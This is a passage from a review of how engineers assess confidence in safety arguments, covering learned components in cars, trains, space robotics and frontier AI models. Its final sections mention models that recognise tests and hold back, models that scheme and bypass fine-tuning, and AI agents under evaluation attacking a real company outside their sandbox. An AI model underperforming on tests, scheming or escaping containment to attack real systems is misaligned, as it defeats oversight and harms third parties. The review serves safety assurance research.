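The conclusion was that the enlarged rectangles always cover the pedestrians in operation. Cheng and colleagues translated all three statements into logic and checked them with an interactive theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the premises by explicit rules. The conclusion did not follow, so they had to add E3, that each label in the training data covers the actual pedestrian, and E4, that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

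E4 is simple geometry, but E3 is a substantial claim about the labels that real labels may not satisfy. Its absence also exposed a problem with Dempster–Shafer theory, a popular way to calculate confidence. The theory lets an assessor divide her belief between "true", "false" and "don't know", and has rules for combining these judgements. An assessor who was completely sure of E1 and E2 might use these rules to conclude that the argument was completely certain, although it didn't work without E3. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat any confidence calculated this way as an upper bound. The product rule also gives only an upper bound, because leaving out a premise has the same effect as giving it a confidence of 1.

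The proof is much less help with E1. To keep the example simple, Cheng and colleagues took E1 to mean that whatever the network does on all the training images, it also does on all images in operation. This is an extremely strong assumption that no engineer would believe about a real network, but a theorem prover does not check whether its premises are true. The proof shows exactly where the argument needs a transfer assumption, but someone still has to find evidence for it. The proof also covers only one small argument, so it gives little idea of how much work a full safety case would take.

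### Updating confidence at run time

Once a car is on the road, new evidence arrives every day. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a way to adjust confidence as it comes in. Subjective logic represents an opinion about a claim by its belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a starting probability for when there is no evidence. After r observations for the claim and s against it,

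b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Uncertainty is 1 with no observations and shrinks as observations accumulate. It therefore distinguishes someone who has seen nothing from someone who has seen a hundred successes and a hundred failures, whereas a single probability of 0.5 would describe both.

Herd and colleagues tried the method on a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In its original test, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the opinion that it performs well started with a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers added uncertainty by hand because the test data might have been poor. A monitor examined the network's output in groups of ten frames and recorded a violation for each frame in which the network missed at least half of the nearby cones.

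Adding these counts to the old ones would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955 after three violations in ten frames, because the original test was so large. Herd and colleagues wanted a faster response, so after adding the counts they move a share of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the violations. If that share equals the disbelief from those ten frames, 3/12, the belief falls to about 0.72. They say that this is not a standard Bayesian update.

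They tested it in a driving simulator. When the network missed several cones, probably because some hid others, belief in its performance dropped and then slowly recovered. Belief rose during a stretch without violations, and some uncertainty remained after a short night drive because there had been few observations.

The tests show that the numbers move in the intended direction, but not that they are accurate. A network that finds 96% of cones will have some bad frames, so one group of bad frames is compatible with the original claim. The result is better for triggering an alarm than for estimating the probability that a claim is true. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although they may show the same cones. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a monitor on a real road would not have.

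### Verbal levels of belief

A number such as 0.72 is usually more precise than the assessor's judgement behind it, and practitioners mostly prefer qualitative methods. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) developed a language called Certus, in which an assessor writes statements such as "I have very high belief that this claim is true". Each phrase stands for a fuzzy set, which has gradual boundaries, so a degree of belief can partly count as "high" and partly as "very high". The assessor also writes rules for how belief passes from one claim to the next.

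Certus can account for defeaters, and its rules can depend on whether a piece of evidence exists or on the current value of a performance indicator. For the pedestrian network, a team could allow high belief in C2 only once it has results from a winter in shadow mode, and lower the belief automatically if a monitor reports too many misses.

Diemert evaluated the language with several analyses and a case study called gVent. The analyses covered how stable belief is as it passes through tall and wide arguments, how sensitive the results are to the inputs, whether the language can express realistic reasoning, and how well it scales to large arguments. A language could do well on all of these while its users were consistently overconfident. To find out, someone would have to check whether claims with "very high" belief turn out to be true more often than claims with "high" belief.

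Verbal estimates have also caused problems in some decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, where officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Certus reduces this risk by defining each phrase, provided that its users know the definitions. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

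### Nine counterexamples

The main critique of numerical confidence is a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), which examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related method, and one used weighted averages. The inventors of each technique had typically applied it to a single example and shown that the answer looked plausible.

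Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer remained plausible. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found a case where it didn't. They could not test the other three this way, because two of the papers had no example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve had failed.

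One common fault was that a technique could hide missing or unfavourable evidence. In an invented example, a technique takes a plain average of a team's confidence across ten hazards. If the team is certain that it has eliminated nine and has done nothing about the tenth, the average is 0.9, which is high for a system with a known, uncontrolled hazard. Another fault was that the result could depend on an arbitrary division of the hazards. If someone lists the tenth hazard as three, the average falls to 9/12, or 0.75, although the system is the same.

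Only two of the techniques came with an empirical test. In one test, 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments, and the technique's answers differed from theirs by roughly one category on a five-point scale. The students' repeated judgements of the same argument varied by about as much. The researchers had also used the students' answers to set up the technique, so some agreement was expected. In the other test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 of them agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway reply that the experts had no data on which to base that judgement. They conclude that nobody should recommend using such techniques to help justify approving a critical system until controlled experiments or historical studies provide better evidence.

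Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques failed because they combined two jobs, checking whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people check soundness first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. The argument would then fail on the tenth hazard before anyone took an average. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their 2025 rules are immune to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples for a similar reason.

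This is a good answer to the averaging example, because the missing work on the hazard is easy to see. It is weaker when the gap is an unwritten premise such as C5b, because the people checking soundness may also miss it. A method that withstands nine known counterexamples still needs evidence that its numbers are right, which is what Graydon and Holloway asked for.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how to use the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby would use a calculated probability to find the weak parts of an argument, and to decide how much assurance a less critical system needs and where more evidence is worth its cost, but not to decide whether a system is safe. These are more modest uses, and errors that affect every option equally do little harm to a comparison. But a shared premise doesn't affect every option equally. In the summer tests example, the comparison was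 wrong, and a team that trusted it could have paid for another summer trial when it needed to film in winter.

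## Applications to learned components in vehicles and space robotics

A team deciding between another summer trial and a winter one needs a list of the unresolved doubts about its network. MDA Space, a Canadian company with more than 40 years' experience of robotics in orbit, records such doubts for a network it is still developing. It works on the safety argument with Critical Systems Labs, a safety engineering firm.

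Most published accounts of this kind were written by the people who built the safety case, and none of those described here has a comparison group. The accounts show that engineers could apply a method to a learned component, and they record the doubts the engineers wrote down. They don't show whether the engineers could have found the same doubts with less effort using another method. The published cases may also be better than average. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, describe faults that recurred in many safety cases they had encountered, mainly for autonomous ground vehicles.

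### A network that monitors a robotic arm

A robotic arm in space sends measurements, called telemetry, to operators on the ground, who look for signs that something is failing. Hand-written rules catch simple anomalies but are hard to extend to complex ones, and operators can miss subtle ones, especially when busy. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a trained network as a third check. A display combines the results, and the operators decide what the arm does next.

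The existing standards for safety-related space software don't account for machine learning. The team therefore borrowed an approach from autonomous vehicles, which is to define what the network does and where, study how it behaves there, and write a safety case. Thales Alenia Space (2025) has a similar plan for its own learned components, which includes safety case modules with stated levels of confidence and independent checks of each model. MDA Space's guiding principle is that adding the network should reduce the system's safety risk.

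The argument has two main branches. The first, "bounded actions", presumably relies on the network only informing the operators and being unable to move the arm. That would be equally true of a monitor with hand-written rules, so it is not a machine-learning premise. The second, "net reduction in safety risk", depends on how the network performs. The team splits this branch according to whether an anomaly is present. If there is one, the network either detects it (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative). If there is none, the network may raise a false alarm.

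The split helps show how a network that controls nothing could still do harm. Suppose operators working alone notice 90% of anomalies and the network detects 80%. If the operators act on every detection, only anomalies that both miss get through. The arm would then be less safe than without the network only if the operators overlooked more than half of the network's misses (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

This apparent margin may not exist, because the anomalies that the network misses may be the ones that people find hard too. Suppose the operators already noticed every anomaly that the network detects and half of the rest. They would still notice 90% overall, but the network would add nothing, and any loss of attention would make the arm less safe. The claim of a net reduction therefore needs the premise that the network detects enough of the anomalies that operators would miss. The team would have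 to check this machine-learning premise again after retraining.

### Doubts about the operators

Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, give one of the defeaters in full: "unless the operator becomes de-sensitized" to the network's reports because too many are false alarms. They also consider the opposite problem, that operators come to trust the network and stop looking for themselves. A designer can't remove both doubts by adjusting the network's threshold, because raising it reduces false alarms but makes the network miss more anomalies, which the operators then have to find themselves.

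The evidence about operators includes a training manual. At least one defeater is still marked "undeveloped" because the team hasn't finished arguing against it. The team can split the doubt about false alarms in the same way as the earlier claim about drivers' reactions to warnings, so that it only has to remeasure the false-alarm rate after retraining.

Casey and colleagues write the argument while the system is being developed, so that open doubts determine what they evaluate next. They consider defeaters an effective guide for choosing evaluations and suggest a similar approach for medical devices and industrial plants.

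### Metamorphic tests

Testers often don't know the right answer for a new input, but they may know how the answer should respond to a change. In metamorphic testing, they take an input that the network handles correctly, alter it, and check whether the new answer is what they expect. The rule that connects the alteration to the expected answer is a metamorphic relation. Gasperski and colleagues wrote 15 of them as a kind of requirement for the network. In preliminary tests, even their best models failed 30 of 150 tests on each of these five:

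| Change to telemetry that the network correctly judged normal | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Shift the time profile by 1 second | still normal |
| Shift input B by 0.1 units | still normal |
| Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to input A | still normal |
| Add the same noise to input B | still normal |
| Add 5% random outliers to both inputs, which had fewer than 2.5% before | anomaly |

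Four of the five relations express the premise that small changes to the input make little difference. An author could easily have left that premise unstated, and it failed in a fifth of these tests. The outlier relation is important because a useless network that called everything normal would fail it but pass the other four.

The team concludes that such tests can reveal a mismatch between an engineer's expectations and a model's behavior. A failed test doesn't show whether the expectations or the model is wrong. Another of the 15 relations requires the network to report an anomaly when the noise on input A has a standard deviation of 1. At 0.25 it should still output "normal", so the engineers have placed the boundary somewhere in between. If the network reports an anomaly at 0.25, it may be too sensitive, or the engineers may have underestimated how unusual such noise is on a real arm.

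All five relations failed exactly 30 times, which is also odd. If the 150 tests were 30 tests on each of five models, a single bad model could account for all the failures. Alternatively, the same 30 stretches of telemetry might have caused the failures for every relation. The slides give no breakdown, so the 20% could reflect either a general weakness or one bad model. Gasperski and colleagues are still investigating whether the relations can distinguish good models from poor ones.

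### Combinatorial tests

A system with many inputs has far too many combinations to test. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for any t inputs, where t is the strength of the test. With three inputs that can each be 0 or 1, there are eight possible tests, but four are enough for t = 2:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. The number of tests rises quickly with t when inputs have more values. Gasperski and colleagues ran the following tests on part of the operating domain and averaged the results over their high-quality models. Sensitivity is the share of anomalies the network detects, and specificity is the share of normal cases it classifies as normal.

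| Strength | Tests | Passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| t = 2 | 441 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0% |
| t = 3 | 1,384 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| t = 4 | 3,970 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 50.0% |

The low specificity is based on very few tests. At t = 1 the models passed every test, so a specificity of 0% means that no test showed normal telemetry. At t = 4 the overall pass rate nearly equals the sensitivity, which is possible only if nearly all the tests contained an anomaly. The published figures imply about 6 to 14 normal cases out of 3,970.

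These tests therefore do little to resolve the doubt that a network's false alarms will make operators ignore its alarms. Suppose one stretch of telemetry in 1,000 contains an anomaly. With a specificity of 99%, operators would get about ten false alarms for each real anomaly, and with 50% they would get about 500. Even if a network passed all 14 tests on normal telemetry, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 19%. To support a lower figure, the team would need a separate test with a lot of normal telemetry.

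The method earned its reputation on conventional software. Gasperski and colleagues cite work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to which testing combinations of up to six inputs finds about 99% of defects. This is plausible for code that people write, because a typical bug appears when a few conditions coincide, such as a low voltage while a joint is moving. A trained network computes its answer from all its inputs together, and nothing in its training guarantees that combinations of six are enough to expose a failure. The 99% is also a share of defects that a programmer can locate and repair, and a network's wrong answers can't be sorted into separate defects in the same way.

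The team doesn't claim that the 99% applies to its network. It is still testing whether better models get better results on combinatorial tests. Even if they do, tests that rank models correctly may not find nearly all of a model's failures. An author who applied the 99% to the network would be relying on a regularity about trained networks, with the defeater "unless the network fails on combinations of more inputs than the tests cover". The results so far give no sign that few failures remain to be found. The failure rate is nearly the same at t = 3 (3.5%) and t = 4 (3.4%), so the larger set found more failures mostly because it contained more tests.

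### Adelard's templates

MDA Space's engineers had to find most of these doubts themselves. A team can instead start from a template, a partly written argument that it adapts to its own system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard wrote a set of templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, with an autonomous transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind. They drew on two workshops in 2020, where people from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters.

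The template for a learned sensor covers a network that classifies objects in camera images. Its argument starts with evidence from development, such as whether the algorithm, data and training process were suitable. This gives an initial degree of belief in the sensor. Results from real and simulated trials then raise or lower this belief, and a side-claim has to justify combining the two kinds of evidence. Where doubts about a claim remain, the argument's author lists them beneath it and derives a second version of the claim with a new level of confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this step to be qualitative in many cases, with engineers dealing with each doubt until they no longer consider it significant.

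Adelard's lists of defeaters contain a counterpart to each of the six common machine-learning premises, although they aren't organised that way.

| Premise | Doubt in the templates | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The test data represent operation | the data do not represent the real world | add data and justify how the team collected them |
| Errors are independent | sensor and monitor find the same situations difficult | use different types of input, or justify a level of dependence |
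| The inputs keep the same distribution | distributions shift over time | collect data continuously and reassess them |
| Small changes make little difference | the algorithm is not stable enough | test with added noise, or combine several networks |
| Retraining preserves behaviour | the monitor becomes outdated as the sensor learns | use a separate template for changes |
| Confidence scores track correctness | nobody has validated the confidence measures enough | get an independent review |

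This makes the templates a better starting point for a checklist than the taxonomy of published defeaters, which has only one subtype for machine learning. But many entries, such as "Amount of data is insufficient", are as general as the earlier doubt about a "black box" in the cruise control. For some doubts, such as the difficulty of comparing performance measures, the suggested response is further research. The templates had not been applied to a specific vehicle when they were published.

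### Guards around a learned sensor

Bloomfield and colleagues expected that learned sensors would not be reliable enough alone, so another template surrounds the sensor with a safety monitor. The monitor has three kinds of guard:

- An environment guard checks whether conditions are suitable, for example with a light sensor that stops a drone from flying in the dark.
- A health guard checks the network itself, for example by slightly altering the most important features of an image and seeing whether the answer changes.
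- A behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits, such as a maximum speed in bad weather.

If a guard finds a problem, a recovery function slows or stops the vehicle. The template keeps machine learning out of the guards because engineers need more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and may be unable to verify a learned guard. Much of the safety argument then depends on components that engineers can check by ordinary means.

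The safety case still depends on machine-learning premises because the guards can catch only certain failures. An output can be wrong and still lie within the permitted limits. This kind of health guard detects unstable outputs, but a network that was never trained on images of wheelchairs may give the same wrong output however the image is altered. The environment guard may not help either if the light is good and the weather is clear.

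Combining several sensors again raises the problem of shared blind spots. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, at least three will detect about 99.1% of them, but they add that the team would need evidence of independence. If none of the sensors can detect 5% of objects, and their remaining misses are independent, a majority detects only about 95%, even though each sensor still detects 90% overall.

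### SMIRK and its eight pedestrians

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians, built by a Swedish group to run in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), the group published a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component. The group followed AMLAS, the six-stage method from York, and produced all 34 pieces of documentation it requires. The project can therefore show what a positive argument reveals without defeaters, and what defeaters might add.

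When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK sends a camera image to a trained detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the result passes these checks. The radar therefore can't serve as a backup for the detector, because the car won't brake on a radar detection alone. SMIRK's main guard, the second network, is also a trained component, unlike Adelard's guards.

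The requirements include some machine-learning premises that other safety cases might leave out. One is a limit on clustered errors. In 99% of sequences of five images, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. A separate requirement allows it to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A detector that missed 7% of images at random would meet the sequence requirement only about 96% of the time, so meeting the average rate is not enough. The developers also kept images from the same video together when they divided the data for training, and engineers from another company did the verification.

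The group divided the simulator's eight human figures between its data sets: three for training, two for the developers' tests, and three for verification (a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker). The verification figures are new to the detector, which makes the test demanding. Each appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, so all 1,848 scenarios use only three people. The separate results for women and children are each based on one figure. An obvious defeater is "unless the detector misses people who look different from these three".

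Borg and colleagues defined the population of pedestrians by the simulator's catalogue, so within the simulator the test data represent operation almost by definition. Real roads have no such catalogue, so a manufacturer who reused the argument for a real car would have to assume that the test results transfer to the road, which SMIRK's argument does not need to do. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also warn that simulated data are especially limited for objects that should not trigger braking. SMIRK represents these with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which are poor substitutes for a deer or a rubbish bin.

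Two other doubts concern the tests of the whole system. The group listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, and chose 25 scenarios meant to include every pair of values. But six figures and five angles make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of those, so 25 scenarios can't include them all. In the published list, only one of the six figures walks straight towards the car. Borg and colleagues may have left out pairs that can't cause a collision, but any of the six could walk towards a car. The second doubt is that 13 of the 25 scenarios show figures from the developers' own training or test data. Both doubts are undermining if the argument describes the tests as complete and independent, and a few more scenarios would remove them.

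Two further defeaters concern what happens after an error. SMIRK permanently ignores any object that the second network has rejected as unfamiliar, even if later images are clearer. The claim that the car brakes for pedestrians therefore needs the defeater "unless the second network rejects a real person". The hazard analysis also rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. The operators of the robotic arm suggest the defeater "unless drivers have come to rely on the system and stopped watching the road".

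A team using AMLAS can still find such doubts. SMIRK's developers held two formal inspections in which reviewers first read a document alone and then met to compare their findings. After one inspection, they added requirements that the detector must work whatever a pedestrian's size and appearance. They also used the fish-counting method, comparing the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how much work remained. But the inspections covered the requirements and the data specification, not the test plan, where a claim that 25 scenarios include every pair belongs.

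### Road standards and driverless trains

SMIRK's safety case is large for a simple system, and industrial cases are larger still. The cruise-control case from the language-model experiments has 317 nodes, according to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026). Slides from Critical Systems Labs quote ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, as saying that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk are not possible. The specification instead sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument, so each carmaker has to find its own premises.

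In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) review work on networks that detect obstacles on the track and find that rail standards offer less guidance. They favour dividing the operating domain into very small parts, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. They expect this to justify only a low level of trust in the network, so they would add conventional components, voting between different networks, and monitors. Like Casey and colleagues, they want engineers to write the safety case during development and use it to make design decisions. Their review contains no finished case or defeaters, but it identifies a problem with any claim that compares a network with people.

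The German research project safe.trAIn considers it appropriate for a perception system to fail in 1% of the situations where the train needs it. The network could instead be required to perform at least as well as a train driver. That would be a strict standard if drivers make one error per 1,000 hours, as a simple estimate suggests. But Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis of accidents in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they had little chance to see the obstacle and react in time. A fairly poor network might improve on that figure.

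Some of the other 70% probably happen because a train takes so long to stop, which would limit a network just as much. A fair comparison would count only the obstacles that someone could have seen early enough. MDA Space needs the same kind of baseline for its claim of a net reduction in risk. It has to measure how many anomalies operators find without the network, and which ones, before the operators get used to its help.

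## Applications to frontier AI models

A developer that claims its language model doesn't help criminals break into computers needs a baseline for what those criminals can do without the model. This claim is part of an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but claims to be able to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do the harm but can be trusted not to.

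Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that their developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and recommends safety cases as one way to do so. Inability arguments, which claim that a model can't do a particular harm, suit weaker models and stop working once a model can do that harm.

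### A cyber-misuse case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025), Steve Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyberattacks. They start from a template by Goemans and colleagues and expand parts of it with invented details. They don't claim the result is a strong argument.

The top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. It has two subclaims:

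- The model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The first subclaim rests on tests. One claim near the bottom is that the model did not score above a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of tasks. This follows directly from a test record, as does C4, the claim that the pedestrian network missed nobody in 3,000 encounters.

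The second subclaim can't rest on tests in the same way, because nobody can test a model on a kind of attack nobody has thought of. The developer instead promises to detect any novel attack and take the model offline within 7 days. That allows 1 day for detection, 5 for revising the safety case and 1 for shutting the model down. The side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay. In another branch, the developer argues that a novel AI-enabled attack won't cause losses of more than $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection, because no novel attack has done so in the past.

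This half of the case is a plan for reacting to harm and no longer provides evidence of what the model cannot do. A reviewer could also record three gaps in it as defeaters. The 7 days in the shutdown plan include the time before anyone detects the attack, while the 7 days in the historical record start at detection. The record also describes attacks by people, but the case needs to address whether a model makes attacks worse. Finally, if someone has stolen a copy of the model, taking the developer's copy offline does not stop the thief from using it.

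Barrett and colleagues attach two defeaters of their own to the shutdown plan. Novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks, and executives under commercial pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure.

### Where the 99.3% comes from

The shutdown plan has seven components that need a probability. Three are the links from evidence to the claims about detection, revision and shutdown. Each link has a side-claim, which makes six, and the seventh component is the side-claim that there are no delays in between. With the paper's illustrative values, the product rule gives

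0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

The doubts add up to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule would give a confidence of −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.

They then ask how high each value must be for 95% confidence in the plan, if all seven are equal to some p:

- Product rule: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927.
- Sum-of-doubts rule: 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929.

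Both come to about 99.3%. The plan is only part of the safety case, and with 70 components, each would need about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for a claim such as "the company will shut the model down within a day", which predicts what executives will do. They add that the requirement might be easier to meet for a claim with several different lines of support.

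None of the seven components is a machine-learning premise. A company that rented out a hand-written hacking tool would need the same claims about its monitoring, its paperwork and its executives. The 99.3% requirement therefore arises from these components alone, and premises about how a trained model behaves would have to be added.

### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues get probabilities by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Each copy had one of 40 roles, such as "Economist - Macroeconomics". The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between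 rounds.

The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. By their measure, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a limited test, because if 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by saying 40% every time, without knowing anything about any single question. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the humans'.

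The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters from the template was to be right. The last column of this table comes from the replacement test, not from the study.

| Doubt | Panel's estimate | Concerns a trained model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | no |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% | no |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | no |
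| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% | no |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | yes |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | yes |
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | yes |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | yes |

The estimates add up to 4.95, so the panel expects about five of the eight doubts to be right. If the doubts were independent, the chance that all eight are wrong would be about 3 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove most of the doubts.

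Ten repetitions of the procedure gave nearly the same answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. The researchers count this as an advantage over human experts, whose answers vary a lot. But fifty copies of one model have learned from the same data and will tend to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A language model is also a questionable source on whether language models scheme. A developer who used these numbers in a safety case would add a new machine-learning premise, that the panel's estimates are accurate, and would have to check it again whenever the panel's model changed.

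### Ranking the doubts

A team can't investigate every doubt at once. Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts about the reasoning, then take those that would force the largest changes if they were right. For the rest they propose a score, in which each w is a weight that the team chooses:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt is right, and impact is how much refuting the doubt would raise confidence in the top claim. With all weights at 1, the doubt about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt about executives scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should deal with undetected attacks first.

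This example doesn't really test the formula. The first doubt is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort, so it comes first under any weights. Adding probability to impact is also awkward, because a doubt with a probability of 0.9 and no impact would score 1.5 for the same effort as the first and go to the top of the list. The researchers notice that impact hardly counts in their example and recommend trying different weights.

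Their checklist of 19 questions is more useful for finding doubts. It covers fallacies, future uncertainty, completeness and the authors' own biases. The entry on circular reasoning describes an evaluation that supports the claim that models lack an ability, but whose designers assumed this from the start. Under overconfidence, it lists evaluation methods that fail to bring out a capability. The checklist has no question about whether the model behaves differently when tested. Some questions are also too easy to tick, such as whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable.

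Barrett and colleagues want challengers inside and outside the company to try to break the argument, because they don't expect its authors to find everything themselves. The challengers would act like a prosecutor opposing a defence lawyer, so that the biases of the two sides cancel out. This works better if the challengers know the system about as well as its developers do, but the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case knew it less well.

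### Three premises about testing

The first half of the case, that the model wouldn't help conventional attackers, depends on three machine-learning premises. All three are transfer assumptions.

- **The tests draw out what the model can do,** unless an attacker gets more from it with better instructions, better tools or further training.
- **The test tasks stand in for real attacks,** unless real attacks need skills that the tasks leave out, or are easier than the tasks.
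- **The model behaves the same when tested,** unless it recognises the test and holds back.

When a safety case relies on a model's inability to do something, a flawed test can strengthen it. A language model that fails at hacking because of a missing tool, a short time limit or a clumsy instruction looks safer, so the developer has less reason to look for these flaws. The makers of the pedestrian network have a strong reason to fix a broken camera, because poor performance weakens their safety case.

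If a model fails an attack task 10 times out of 10, that rules out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 10 attempts about 60% of the time, but an attacker who let it try 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

The third premise has no counterpart in the earlier examples, because brakes cannot recognise a test track. Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs that it has recognised a test. This only helps if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, which is another premise about trained models.

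### From 16 steps to a completed attack

In 2025 a developer could support an inability argument with the premise that models of this kind fail partway through long attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tests this on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. By April 2026, however, the company's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

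The old measurement of Opus 4.6 is still correct, but the regularity now has a counterexample. If a developer had tagged the regularity as described earlier, this result would trigger a review of every safety case that relies on it, including those for other companies' models. A developer could still show by testing that its own, weaker model can't complete the range, but it could no longer cite general experience with such models.

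One result is an average number of steps and the other is a count of full completions, so they don't show how much better the newer model is. A model that always gets stuck halfway averages 16 steps, and so does one that completes all 32 steps half the time and none the other half, but the second is far more dangerous. Three completions in 10 attempts are also compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

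Completing a cyber range also does not prove that a model could break into a particular company. Real networks may have staff and software that look for intruders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access. The designers of a range also make sure that a route to the end exists. In Assurance 2.0, the result is an exploratory defeater, which leaves the claim "this model would not help attackers" unsupported but does not prove it false. The developer can instead make the narrower claim that the model can't get into well-defended networks, but supporting that claim requires tests against defenders.

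A more direct counterexample came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was a real target rather than one built to be attacked. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely only on sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems.

Once inability fails, the developer needs another kind of argument, and the alternatives depend more heavily on machine-learning premises. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that a model is safe because it is honest. Developers train the model in a debate game, where AI systems argue against each other. The case has four key claims, which fit the three kinds of machine-learning premise quite well:

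| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| The model has become good at the debate game | measurement |
| Good performance in the game implies that a system is mostly honest | regularity |
| The model will not become much less honest during deployment | transfer assumption |
| The deployment context tolerates some errors | mainly a fact about the environment |

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which no test of a single model could establish. The sketch lists open research problems that would need to be solved before the argument is compelling.

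### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents.

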